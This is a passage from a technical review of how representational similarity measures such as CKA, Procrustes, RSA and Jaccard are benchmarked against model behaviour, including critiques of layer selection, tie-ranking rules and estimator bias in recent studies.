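| | CCA | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Procrustes, linear CKA and RSA agree best with behaviour and best separate trained from untrained models. The other three, mutual nearest neighbours and the two matching scores, agree less with behaviour, and the paper shows their values only in a chart.

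Neuroscientists commonly use linear predictivity to predict brain activity from a network. Bo and colleagues attribute its low scores to its flexibility. A trained network contains so much information that a linear map can often predict an untrained network's activations well, so the two count as similar.

CCA may have been at a disadvantage because most of the networks have more neurons in the tested layer (at least 2,048) than any of the datasets has images (at most 1,500). Unless Bo and colleagues first reduced the number of neurons, CCA could not tell full-rank representations apart.

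Soft-matching is best at telling convolutional networks from transformers. The result held when the researchers compared 768 randomly chosen neurons from each model, so differences in layer width don't fully explain it. Behavioural scores hardly separate these architectures, with d′ values of at most 0.61, compared with at least 1.68 for trained and untrained models. Bo and colleagues therefore prioritise measures that distinguish trained from untrained models. Someone who wants to know whether two networks solve a task in the same way could reasonably prefer soft-matching, because networks with different internal workings can make the same mistakes.

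### How much of the agreement comes from untrained models

The correlations with behaviour pool trained and untrained models. An untrained network differs from a trained one in both its representation and its answers, so a measure can get a high correlation just by separating the two groups.

A simple calculation shows how high. Suppose that there are as many pairs of trained models as mixed pairs (with 13 trained and six untrained entries, there are 78 of each), and leave out the 15 pairs of untrained models. Let m be the measure's d′ and b the d′ of the behavioural score. If the measure and the behavioural score are completely unrelated within each set of pairs, their overall correlation is

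r = mb / √((4 + m²)(4 + b²)).

Bo and colleagues do not state b for the average of their nine scores, so the table uses two values, 1.68 (the d′ of the weakest score) and 3.

| Measure | m | r if b = 1.68 | r if b = 3 | Reported correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 3.73 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| CCA | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The separation of trained from untrained models could therefore account for nearly all of the reported agreement, and for the large gap between Procrustes and the other two measures. Procrustes may still track finer differences in behaviour. Repeating the correlations with only the trained models would show whether it does.

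### Comparing seeds and comparing architectures

| | ReSi, Tests 1 and 2 | Ding and colleagues | Bo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Ten of one architecture | Five to 100 of one architecture | 19 entries from several architectures |
| What differs | Seed | Seed, layer, deleted components | Architecture, training method, whether trained at all |
| Behaviour | The models' own outputs | New classifiers, or accuracy on unusual inputs | New classifiers |
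| Comparisons | All pairs | Each with the most accurate | All pairs |

In ReSi's vision tests, the average correlation with differences in predicted probabilities is 0.27 for Procrustes and 0.24 for CKA. Bo and colleagues report 0.70 and 0.66. The two suites use different behavioural scores, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but much of the gap probably comes from the choice of models.

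Any measure's scores vary partly for reasons unrelated to behaviour. Suppose this irrelevant variation has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the models differ enough that the relevant part of the score has a standard deviation of 0.15, the correlation between the score and behaviour can be at most 0.15 / √(0.15² + 0.05²), or 0.95. If the models are so alike that the relevant part has a standard deviation of only 0.01, the correlation can be at most 0.20.

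Very different models may also favour different measures. Training groups images of the same category together, which creates strong directions of variation that a network with random weights lacks. CKA depends mostly on the strongest directions, so it should detect this difference easily. In a related criticism, *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) argues that when images span many categories, CKA measures shared competence at the task more than shared representation, and that restricting the images to dog breeds reveals disagreement within the category. Most of Bo and colleagues' datasets span 16 broad categories, such as aeroplanes and trucks.

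Two trained models that differ only in seed have both learned these categories, so they are more likely to differ in finer details, such as which photographs of dogs a network places next to each other. This may be why Jaccard similarity, which compares nearest neighbours, ranks first among the well-known measures in ReSi's vision tests, while mutual nearest neighbours is not among the top three for Bo and colleagues.

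The choice of layer also seems to matter less when models are very different. Bo and colleagues repeated their comparisons at 60%, 70% and 80% of each network's depth, and the similarities correlated at 0.86 on average with those from the layer before the classifier. Different measures applied at the same depth correlated at only 0.73. On HANS, by contrast, the models differed only in fine-tuning seed, and moving from layer 7 to layer 12 removed most of CKA's correlation.

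Leaving out untrained models changes the ranking. *Measuring the Measures*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, separates 35 trained image models into six families by architecture and by whether training used labels. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to more measures, including linear CKA.

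| Measure | d′ between model families |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft-matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 3.03 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.02 |

Procrustes, which separated trained from untrained models well, now ranks below RSA, CKA and soft-matching. Linear predictivity is still last, but its d′ is much higher than the 0.55 it had with untrained models. The increase fits the explanation that its main weakness is predicting random networks too well.

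These d′ values overstate how cleanly the measures separate individual pairs. If the scores were normally distributed, RSA's 3.95 would mean that a pair from the same family scores higher than a pair from different families 99.7% of the time. When *Measuring the Measures* pooled all the pairs, it found 92.6%. Part of the difference may come from pooling, because some families are more uniform than others.

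None of these studies of different architectures replaces a test on seeds. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only coarse distinctions, and they leave differences in initialization to future work. They also do not expect a good measure to reproduce behaviour exactly, since two networks can give the same answers in different ways. Almudévar and Ortega likewise found that models with close to the maximum representational similarity almost always had similar accuracy, but so did many pairs with low representational similarity. A fairer test would penalize a measure only for giving high similarity to models that behave differently.

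## New measures scored on the same tests: diffusion geometry

Most tests in these suites compare a single layer from each network, and ReSi's prediction tests always use the last layer. In May 2026, Khandait and Gerken introduced measures that can combine several layers. They scored the measures on ReSi's public models and on the hardest task in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, and report state-of-the-art results on both. *Discrete Geometry for Comparing and Transferring Neural Representations*, Khandait's 2026 master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, presents the same measures and also uses their geometry to train a small network to imitate a larger one.

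The measures come from diffusion geometry, which describes a set of points by how a random walk moves between them. The walk is more likely to step between similar points, so its path shows which points belong together.

### From a similarity table to a random walk

CKA compares two tables of dot products between inputs. Khandait and Gerken turn each table into the probabilities of a random walk:

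1. Centre the table, so that every row and column adds up to zero. Call the result C.
2. Find the entry of C that is furthest from zero, and let c be its absolute value. Multiply C by α = 1/(N × c), where N is the number of inputs.
3. Add 1/N to every entry. The result, P, has no negative entries, and each of its rows adds up to 1.

The entry Pᵢⱼ is the probability that a walk at input i goes to input j next.

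Suppose a layer has one neuron, with activations of 5, 4 and 0 for three inputs. The mean is 3, so the centred activations are 2, 1 and −3, and C contains their pairwise products. The entry furthest from zero is 9, so α = 1/(3 × 9) = 1/27. The first entry of P is 1/3 + 4/27, or about 0.48.

| | C: input 1 | C: input 2 | C: input 3 | P: input 1 | P: input 2 | P: input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
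| **Input 1** | 4 | 2 | −6 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| **Input 2** | 2 | 1 | −3 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| **Input 3** | −6 | −3 | 9 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.67 |

From input 1, the walk often goes to input 2, which has a similar activation, and rarely to input 3.

This conversion doesn't change the CKA score, because subtracting 1/3 from every entry of P gives C divided by 27, and CKA ignores constant factors. Khandait and Gerken prove the same for a class of measures that includes distance correlation. The conversion is useful because it allows operations that make sense for random walks.

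The walk is much less local than the three-input example suggests. No entry of P can exceed 2/N, so on the 5,000 test images of ImageNet100 the most likely next image has a probability of at most 0.04%, compared with 0.02% if every image were equally likely. Khandait and Gerken acknowledge that a single step is close to uniform. The theory they build on assumes steps within a small neighbourhood, but they argue that its proofs do not need this assumption.

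### Longer walks

Multiplying P by itself gives the probabilities for two steps. In the example, the chance of getting from input 1 to input 3 rises from 11% to 22%, because the walk can now go through input 2. Multi-Scale CKA compares two networks' tables after t steps, so the comparison should reflect wider neighbourhoods.

The algebra gives a simpler description. The rows and columns of C add up to zero, so the cross terms disappear when P multiplies itself, and

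Pᵗ = U + αᵗCᵗ,

where U is the table with 1/N in every position. Centring removes U, so Multi-Scale CKA is the cosine between Cᵗ and C′ᵗ. For two shared directions whose variances differ by a factor of nine, the weighting goes from 81 to 1 in ordinary CKA to 81² to 1, or 6,561 to 1, with two steps. A longer walk therefore gives even more weight to the strongest directions, which CKA already favours.

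The version that Khandait and Gerken tested cannot differ much from the original measure, because its final score is a weighted average of the ordinary comparison (two thirds) and the two-step comparison (one third).

### Walks through several layers

The other new measures use *alternating diffusion*, a method for combining several views of the same thing, such as different sensors' recordings of a sleeping person. The walk takes its first step with one layer's probabilities, its second with another layer's, and so on. For layers 1 to n, the combined table is

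F = Pₙ … P₂P₁ = U + (αₙ … α₁) Cₙ … C₁.

AD-CKA and AD-DistCorr build one such table for each network and compare the two tables with the formulas for CKA and distance correlation. They therefore compare whole networks, or at least the selected layers, rather than individual layers.

Multiplication keeps the patterns that the layers have in common. Suppose every selected layer separates animals from vehicles, but only the first also separates bright photographs from dark ones. If the two patterns are uncorrelated, the brightness pattern disappears from the product. The theory assumes that the layers share some content and that their differences are otherwise independent. Khandait and Gerken call this an idealization, because each layer is computed from the one before. For some tasks, they therefore chose layers some distance apart.

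The product also exaggerates differences in strength, so weak patterns have almost no influence on the score. If one shared pattern has nine times the variance of another in each of five layers, the ratio in the product is 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1.

Khandait and Gerken note a related limitation. As the number of layers grows, F approaches the uniform table U, and rounding errors become larger than the difference between them. They use at most eight layers and high-precision arithmetic. Since U cancels out of the score, multiplying the centred tables directly and rescaling after each step should avoid the rounding problem, though the strongest shared pattern would still dominate.

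### The headline results

The main results cover eight combinations of model and target. The table gives the Spearman correlations, with the best of ReSi's 24 measures beside the best new one:

| Setting | Target | Best older measure | Best new measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST2 | Accuracy | Uniformity difference, 0.35 | AD-CKA, 0.43 |
| SmolLM2, SST2 | Accuracy | Size-and-shape distance, 0.57 | AD-CKA, 0.58 |
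| ResNet18, ImageNet100 | Accuracy | CKA, 0.36 | Multi-Scale CKA, 0.38 |
| ResNet101, ImageNet100 | Accuracy | CKA, 0.16 | Multi-Scale CKA, 0.18 |
| VGG11, ImageNet100 | Accuracy | RSA, 0.24 | AD-DistCorr, 0.32 |
| VGG19, ImageNet100 | Accuracy | PWCCA, 0.11 | AD-DistCorr, 0.19 |
| BERT, SST2 | JSD | Rank similarity, 0.56 | Multi-Scale DistCorr, 0.41 |
| SmolLM2, SST2 | JSD | Distance correlation, 0.57 | AD-DistCorr, 0.74 |

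The new measures lead in seven of the eight rows. The lead for SmolLM2 on JSD stands out at 0.17. The leads on accuracy range from 0.01 to 0.08, which is small for correlations computed over 45 pairs drawn from only ten models. Switching CKA to a different standard kernel, the radial basis function (RBF), lowers its score for ResNet18 from 0.36 to 0.25, so a lead of 0.02 does not show that one measure is better.

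The JSD results for BERT may not be directly comparable. The significance stars that Klabunde and colleagues print for this setting are consistent with 190 pairs of models, while Khandait and Gerken describe 45.

### Results outside the main table

The appendix to the paper contains the other settings, including two further new measures that use the RBF kernel. Across all domains, it compares old and new measures on accuracy in 22 settings. The new measures come first in six, which are exactly the six in the main table, and tie for first in two more, both with ALBERT. These are some of the settings that the main table leaves out:

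| Setting (accuracy) | Best older measure | Best new measure |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| SmolLM2, MNLI | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| ResNet34, ImageNet100 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet100 | 0.47 | −0.23 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet100 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| GCN, Flickr | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| GraphSAGE, Flickr | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| GCN, OGBN-Arxiv | 0.37 | −0.02 |
| GraphSAGE, OGBN-Arxiv | 0.25 | 0.15 |
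| GAT, OGBN-Arxiv | 0.43 | 0.01 |

Khandait and Gerken call their graph results mixed. None of the new measures ranks first on accuracy in any of the nine graph settings they report, though two come close for GCN on Flickr.

If the six new measures and the 25 older ones (ReSi's 24 and RBF-CKA) were equally good, and so equally likely to come first, the new ones would win about four of the 22 settings. The six they won is not far from that.

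The abstract claims state-of-the-art results in "accuracy and output correlation for both language and vision tasks". The evidence for output correlation in vision is weak. On JSD, the new measures lead for none of the seven ImageNet100 architectures. On output disagreement, they lead for two, most clearly for ResNet18, where AD-CKA scores 0.54 and the best older measure scores 0.47. In language, a new measure leads on JSD in only one of six settings, SmolLM2 on SST2.

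In the shortcut design test, all six new measures have an AUPRC of at least 0.96 for BERT on SST2, while the best of ReSi's 24 measures has 0.64. But RBF-CKA, an older formula that Khandait and Gerken added to the comparison, also scores 1.00. Multi-Scale CKA scores 1.00 and ordinary CKA 0.38, even though the ordinary score makes up two thirds of the multi-scale one. This pattern suggests that the new scores come from different models or groups than the published ones. Rerunning ordinary CKA on the same models and groups as the new measures would test this.

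### Tuning to the benchmark

AD-CKA and AD-DistCorr need a list of layers, and Khandait and Gerken used different lists for different models and tests. They number the layers from the input, starting at 0:

| Model | Layers for accuracy | Layers for JSD and disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ALBERT | 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 | 11, 12 |
| SmolLM2 | 17, 21, 24 | 21, 22, 23, 24 |
| ResNet18 | 1, 4, 7, 9 | 8, 9 |
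| ResNet34 | 11, 14, 17 | 15, 16, 17 |
| VGG11 | 4, 6, 8 | 7, 8 |
| VGG19 | 0, 3, 6, 9, 13, 16 | 14, 15, 16 |
| ViT-B/32, ViT-L/32 | 7, 10, 12 | 11, 12 |

They write that layers spread across the network work best for accuracy, while the deepest layers work best for outputs. But no single rule produces the accuracy lists. VGG19's list spans the whole network, while SmolLM2's covers only about the last third. They don't describe using a separate set of models to choose the lists, and their account of which selections work best suggests that they compared scores on the benchmark itself.

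Choosing settings by their benchmark scores makes a measure look better than it is. If a measure had no relationship with accuracy, its correlation across 45 independent pairs would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Trying ten unrelated lists of layers and keeping the best would then give a correlation of 0.23 on average. Overlapping lists would reduce this figure, and dependence between pairs would increase it. The older measures did not have this advantage, because Klabunde and colleagues gave each of them one fixed setting.

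Khandait and Gerken used the same lists for SST2 and MNLI, so the language results partly test whether the lists reflect how these networks work. If they do, the lists should do well on both datasets.

| Measure and target | Model | SST2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CKA, accuracy | BERT | 0.43 | −0.09 |
| | ALBERT | 0.14 | −0.25 |
| | SmolLM2 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| AD-DistCorr, JSD | BERT | 0.38 | 0.03 |
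| | ALBERT | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| | SmolLM2 | 0.74 | −0.34 |

The two best results, 0.58 and 0.74, both disappear on MNLI. Part of the drop is due to the dataset, because ordinary CKA also falls on JSD for SmolLM2, from 0.52 to 0.08. But aligned cosine similarity scores 0.66 in the same setting, so the representations still contain the relevant information. Khandait and Gerken suggest that the patterns they found "reflect a genuine property of language transformers". The MNLI results are evidence against that, at least for these lists of layers.

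Researchers who benchmark a new measure could avoid the problem by setting a rule in advance, such as using five evenly spaced layers, or by choosing layers on one dataset and reporting results only on another.

### More information or a better formula?

On ReSi, AD-CKA uses up to seven layers of each network, while the older measures use only the last. Khandait and Gerken consider the comparison fair because they want to know whether combining layers gives a better measure of similarity between networks. The comparison can test that, but not whether random walks are a good way to combine the layers.

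The multi-scale measures use the same single layer as the older measures, so the two groups can be compared fairly. In the main table, the multi-scale measures improve on the best older accuracy score only for ResNet18 and ResNet101, by 0.02 each. All the larger gains come from measures that use extra layers.

A simple control would be to compute ordinary CKA on each selected layer and average the scores. If the average did as well as AD-CKA, the gain would come from the extra layers rather than from the multiplication. This control would take little extra computation, because AD-CKA already needs a similarity table for every selected layer.

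### The antonym and numerical stress tests

Khandait and Gerken used all eight layers on the hardest task from Ding and colleagues, which has 100 BERT models that differ in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. This result is more convincing than those on ReSi because they did not select layers.

Their table reports Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The two column labels are swapped. Khandait and Gerken give Procrustes a τ of 0.24 and a ρ of 0.18 on the antonym test, but the original values are a ρ of 0.243 and a τ of 0.178. The swap almost certainly affects AD-CKA too, since ρ is usually about one and a half times τ when correlations are weak. With the labels corrected, the results are:

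| Test and coefficient | AD-CKA | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, ρ | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Antonym, τ | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Numerical, ρ | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Numerical, τ | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

AD-CKA leads on both tests. On the antonym test, it also beats every older measure's best-layer correlation, the highest of which is 0.35. On the numerical test, CKA's 0.26 at layer 6 is higher than AD-CKA's 0.20, though nobody could have known in advance that layer 6 would be best.

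Inputs are unequal here too. For the older measures, the table averages eight correlations, each from a single layer. For AD-CKA, it gives one correlation from all eight layers together. Averaging the *scores* of several layers before computing the correlation would cancel some of the noise. If each layer's score has a correlation r with the accuracy gap, and the scores of any two layers have a correlation c with each other, the average of n layers has a correlation of

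r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)c)).

For CKA on the antonym test, r is about 0.23. With eight layers, the average would reach 0.30 if c is 0.5, and 0.41 if c is 0.2. Plain averaging could therefore produce a good part, perhaps all, of AD-CKA's lead. The shared pretraining seeds also make 0.41 weaker evidence than it looks.

### Measures that keep only near neighbours

Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025) proposed two variants to improve CKA in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*. In ordinary CKA, a few inputs that lie far from the rest can dominate the score. The first variant, kCKA, keeps only the similarities between each input and its 100 nearest neighbours. The second, manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), also measures each neighbour's distance relative to that of the closest neighbour and scales the weights so that they add up to the same total for every input. Both use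 a single layer, like the measures in ReSi.

They ran ReSi's tests on ImageNet100, MNLI and the three graph datasets, but left out the augmentation test for vision. By average rank, MKA did best in vision, just ahead of kCKA. Ordinary CKA was clearly best in language, and on graphs MKA was level with other measures that focus on near neighbours.

MKA's individual vision scores are less impressive than its rank. Its correlation with JSD averages 0.17 over the seven ImageNet100 architectures, above linear CKA's 0.07 but below Jaccard similarity's 0.21. Its correlation with accuracy averages only 0.03. On random labels, MKA and linear CKA both average 0.89.

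Choosing MKA's neighbourhood size leaves less room for tuning than choosing a list of layers. When Islam and colleagues tried four neighbourhood sizes, none of the seven accuracy correlations changed by more than 0.09.

Their rerun also reproduces some of ReSi's results more closely than others. For linear CKA, all seven accuracy correlations match the published ones to two decimal places. For RTD, which relies on random samples of the inputs, the correlation for VGG11 is 0.15 instead of −0.19. This change, which could come from a different sample or a difference in the code, is larger than any lead in Khandait and Gerken's main table.

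For VGG19, kCKA has an accuracy correlation of 0.58 using only the last layer. Khandait and Gerken's best score for that network, published seven months later, is 0.25 in the appendix and 0.19 in the main table, which is higher than the scores of ReSi's original measures but lower than kCKA's. But kCKA is no more dependable, since its accuracy correlations for the other six networks lie between −0.16 and 0.15, and its correlation with output disagreement for ResNet18 is −0.56.

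## The overall ranking and why no measure wins everywhere

Like kCKA, most older measures do well in some settings and badly in others. To compare all 24 measures, Klabunde and colleagues rank them in every combination of test, dataset and architecture, with 1 as the best rank. For each domain, they then plot each measure's ranks and order the measures by median rank.

Ranks put Spearman correlations and AUPRCs on a common scale, so a domain's results fit in one chart. But ranks don't show how far apart the measures scored, and the order depends partly on how the researchers count.

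### How counting rules can change the order

Klabunde and colleagues give tied measures the best rank of their group. If three measures share the top score, all three rank first and the next one ranks fourth. This invented example has four measures and three settings, with ranks in brackets:

| Setting | Jaccard | CKA | Orthogonal Procrustes | Angular shape metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 (1) | 0.99 (4) | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) |
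| B | 0.80 (2) | 0.90 (1) | 0.70 (3) | 0.70 (3) |
| C | 0.70 (4) | 0.80 (3) | 0.90 (1) | 0.90 (1) |
| *Median rank* | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Procrustes comes first, Jaccard second and CKA last. Three other ways of counting give different median ranks:

| Counting rule | Procrustes | Jaccard | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Tied measures get the average of the places they fill | 2 | 2 | 3 |
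| Only one of the two Procrustes variants takes part | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Setting B's test has two more architectures, with the same order | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The overall ranking can change even when the measures perform no differently. If tied measures each get the average of the places they share, Procrustes no longer leads. Removing the angular shape metric, which always orders pairs the same way as Orthogonal Procrustes, brings CKA level with Jaccard. Adding two architectures to one test reverses the whole order.

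All three issues arise in ReSi. Ties are common on its easier tests. For SmolLM2 on SST2 with random labels, fifteen measures have an AUPRC of 1.00, so CKA ranks 16th with 0.99. For BERT on SST2 with shortcuts, CKA scores only 0.38 but ranks higher, at 13th. These ranks are based on the published scores, which have two decimal places. The two equivalent Procrustes variants push every measure below them down one extra place, which is a small change among 24 measures but can matter when medians are close.

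The number of settings per test is fairly even within each domain. The main tables contain 59 combinations for graphs, 34 for language and 82 for vision, if Test 2 counts once. Test 2 has two targets, output disagreement and JSD, and counting both would raise the share of ranks from the two prediction tests from about a third to about 44%. The architectures are less balanced. In most tests, ten of the fourteen vision settings use ResNets or VGGs, so the vision ranking mainly describes convolutional networks.

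### The ranking by domain

| Domain | Leading measures | CKA's place |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | Neighbourhood measures (Jaccard, rank and second-order cosine similarity) | 11th |
| Language | CKA | 1st |
| Vision | Jaccard similarity | 8th |

Orthogonal Procrustes ranks in the top half in all three domains. The widely used measures RSA and SVCCA do not stand out. Alignment, similarity-matrix and neighbourhood measures generally do better than measures based on canonical correlation, topology or summary statistics. Jaccard similarity's success in vision, where researchers had rarely used it, surprised Klabunde and colleagues.

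A measure can rank first overall without winning in most settings. The published scores for Tests 1 to 5 cover 28 language settings, if JSD is the target in Test 2 and the representation is the token that the classifier reads. CKA is alone in first place in one of these settings and ties for first in two more. Its worst rank is 17th and its median rank is 5.5. Distance correlation has a slightly better median of 4.5 across the same settings. ReSi's own ranking also includes the layer test, and may include output disagreement and averaged tokens, so the order of the top two seems to depend on which results are counted. The paper allows for this by recommending either CKA or distance correlation for language models.

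ReSi's domains also differ in several ways that could affect the ranking, including the number of classes. The language datasets have two or three classes, the graph datasets between seven and forty, and the vision datasets 100. A classifier needs only one direction to separate two classes, and CKA depends mostly on the strongest directions. With 100 classes, the relevant information has to occupy many directions, and an input's nearest neighbours may be more informative. This could explain why CKA leads in language and Jaccard similarity in vision. If so, Jaccard similarity might also be the better choice for a language model that sorts text into 100 topics. ReSi has no such model, so it cannot separate the effect of the domain from that of the number of classes.

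### Do the other suites agree?

The three suites agree most clearly about Orthogonal Procrustes:

| Measure | ReSi | Ding and colleagues | Bo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | Top half in every domain | Recommended for its consistency | Agrees best with behaviour |
| CKA | 1st, 8th or 11th | Close behind Procrustes on average | Second |
| RSA | Does not stand out | Not tested | Third |
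| Canonical correlation | Among the weaker families | PWCCA strong on some tasks, weak on others | Lowest agreement |
| Shared neighbours | Lead in vision and graphs | Not tested | Outside the top three |

Procrustes is rarely the best measure in a ReSi setting, but it is also rarely among the worst. Ding and colleagues recommended it for much the same reason. It is a reasonable default for a researcher who knows little about how two networks might differ.

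The suites disagree most about neighbourhood measures, probably because Bo and colleagues compare much more varied models than ReSi's prediction tests do.

### Why the winner changes

Some of the variation is noise. In Test 1, most of the ImageNet100 correlations are no larger than chance would produce, so the top measure there would probably change with a new set of ten models. This noise moves every measure's median towards the middle of the table and makes a consistent winner less likely, even if one measure really is better.

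The differences in the design tests are too large and systematic to be noise. In vision, the RSM norm difference does better than Procrustes on the random-label test but worse on the shortcut test, probably because only the random labels consistently changed the overall size of the activations.

Every measure ignores certain changes by construction, so it misses some differences. If a training condition changes only the size of the activations, a measure that ignores size cannot do better than chance. If the condition changes only which inputs are neighbours, the three summary statistics cannot detect it.

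Measures that ignore fewer changes can also do worse, because seeds also change representations in ways unrelated to the test. Permutation Procrustes ignores only the order of the neurons, so it also responds to every rotation that a new seed produces. On ImageNet100, it scores lower than Orthogonal Procrustes in the shortcut test for all seven architectures. Klabunde and colleagues title their discussion of these results "No Free Lunch" and suggest that some tasks may need specialized measures.

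### What rescaling changes

Orthogonal Procrustes and the size-and-shape distance show how much one preprocessing step can matter. Only Orthogonal Procrustes removes differences in overall size. The table gives their average scores over ReSi's graph and language settings:

| Test | Graphs: Procrustes | Graphs: size-and-shape | Language: Procrustes | Language: size-and-shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
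| JSD (correlation) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Random labels (AUPRC) | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shortcuts (AUPRC) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Augmentation (AUPRC) | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Keeping the size helps with random labels in both language and graphs, and makes no difference on average with shortcuts. For JSD, it helps in language but removes nearly all of the correlation in graphs. The largest reversal is for GraphSAGE on Flickr, where Procrustes scores 0.63 and the size-and-shape distance scores −0.18. With augmentation, the effect also goes in opposite directions in the two domains.

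Klabunde and colleagues suggest that if rescaling consistently made results worse, the size of the activations would probably carry meaning. In these averages, rescaling does not consistently make results worse. Activation size seems to carry information about some differences between models but to vary for unrelated reasons in other cases.

Keeping the size can even hurt when size is the only thing that separates two groups. Suppose that one group's representations have size 1 and the other's have size 1.5, and that any two networks match equally well after rotation, with n = 0.8. The formulas for the two distances then give:

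| Pair | Orthogonal Procrustes | Size-and-shape distance | Difference in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the small group | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 |
| One from each group | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| Both from the large group | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0 |

Procrustes doesn't separate the groups at all. The size-and-shape distance groups the small networks correctly, but it places two large networks further apart than a large and a small one, because it also magnifies the other differences between large networks. Comparing only the sizes would separate the groups perfectly. If the networks matched better after rotation, with n = 0.9, the size-and-shape distance would separate the groups too. The result therefore depends on both how much the seeds vary and what the training condition changed.

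### A case where the measures mostly agree

Khaous and Wisniewski argue that researchers have spent too much effort on choosing between measures. In their October 2026 study of vowels, RSA, CKA and Procrustes scored 27 representations of speech against the same acoustic map. The table gives the rank correlations between the orders that the measures produced:

| Measures | All 27 | 16 trained and spectral | The same 16, English only |
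|---|---|---|---|
| RSA and CKA | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| RSA and Procrustes | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| CKA and Procrustes | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

On all three measures, pretrained speech and audio models also matched the vowel map better than plain spectral features did. The gap was 9.4% for RSA, 8.7% for CKA and 6.7% for Procrustes, as a percentage of the range from an untrained network's score to a perfect match.

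Much of the agreement across all 27 comes from easy comparisons. Nine of the representations come from untrained networks and two from a model trained on images. On RSA, the untrained networks typically score 0.50 and the pretrained audio models 0.90, so almost any reasonable measure will rank the two groups correctly. Agreement drops without these eleven representations. ReSi's prediction tests are harder still, because all ten models share an architecture and a training recipe. The vowel study also includes no neighbourhood measures, the type on which the benchmark suites disagree most.

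Its more practical finding is that a verdict can depend on choices the measure leaves open. RSA does not specify how to calculate the distance between two inputs. Procrustes needs representations with equal numbers of dimensions, so an analyst who compares a wide layer with a narrow one has to decide how many to keep. Khaous and Wisniewski varied both choices. In four of the five combinations of subject area and number of dimensions, changing the distance formula changed the verdict, though not always in the same direction.

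Choosing the best layer of each network also had a clear effect. A deep model has many layers, so it has many chances at a high score, while a set of spectral features has only one. This advantage accounted for 46% of the reported margin. The choice of vowels had the largest effect on the gap, and the only one that clearly exceeded the rest. The effects of the distance formula, the number of dimensions and the choice of measure were similar, with overlapping margins of error.

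The choice of vowels changed the order of the models more when fewer vowels were used. Among the 16 trained and spectral representations in English, two random sets of fourteen vowels gave orders with a correlation of 0.84, so the choice of vowels changed the order less than switching between RSA and Procrustes, whose orders had a correlation of 0.64. With five vowels, the correlation was only 0.31, so the choice of vowels changed the order more than the choice of measure did. ReSi uses thousands of separate photographs or nodes, so its rankings should be less sensitive to which ones it includes, although nobody has tested this.

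### One name for several formulas

Studies often use the same name for different calculations. Cloos and colleagues collected about 100 similarity measures from 14 code packages and gave each a standard name. They ran implementations that shared a name on the same synthetic data and refined the name if the scores differed. They also found formulas that go by several names. One family of "shape metrics" gives canonical correlation analysis or Orthogonal Procrustes, depending on the setting of a parameter.

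The versions of CKA differ partly in how they estimate the dependence between the two tables, and this choice can matter a great deal when there are few inputs. Consider two unrelated networks with D neurons each, whose activations on N inputs are independent random numbers of equal variance. With the standard estimator, their linear CKA is about

D / (N + D).

For unrelated representations with 40 inputs and 20 neurons, the size of the synthetic datasets that Cloos and colleagues used, the standard CKA estimator gives a score of 0.33, while an unbiased estimator would give about zero. With 5,000 inputs and 512 neurons, the standard estimator gives about 0.09. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the exact figures will differ. Within a ReSi setting, all models have the same width and receive the same inputs, so this bias should have little effect on their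 order. The bias can mislead anyone who compares raw CKA scores from layers of different widths or from different studies.

Studies also implement RSA differently. ReSi compares the two tables using Spearman correlation, while Bo and colleagues use Kendall's τ. Khaous and Wisniewski fill the tables with cosine distances instead of Pearson correlations. A good result for RSA in one study therefore may not apply to the version in another.

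Even the two suites' neighbourhood measures can order pairs differently. Bo and colleagues divide the number of shared neighbours by k, whereas Jaccard similarity divides it by the number of distinct inputs in the two neighbour sets combined. Suppose that, with k set to 10, every input in one pair of networks keeps five of its neighbours. In another pair, half of the inputs keep all ten and the other half keep none. Bo and colleagues' formula gives both pairs an average of 0.50, but Jaccard similarity gives the first pair 0.33 and the second 0.50.

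### Running times and failed calculations

The measures also differ greatly in how long they take. The table gives ReSi's average times in seconds for one comparison:

| Measure | GCN | BERT | ResNet18 | ResNet101 | ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude difference | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| CKA | 0.04 | 0.11 | 5.2 | 110 | 0.74 |
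| Distance correlation | 2.3 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 82 | 4.8 |
| Jaccard similarity | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
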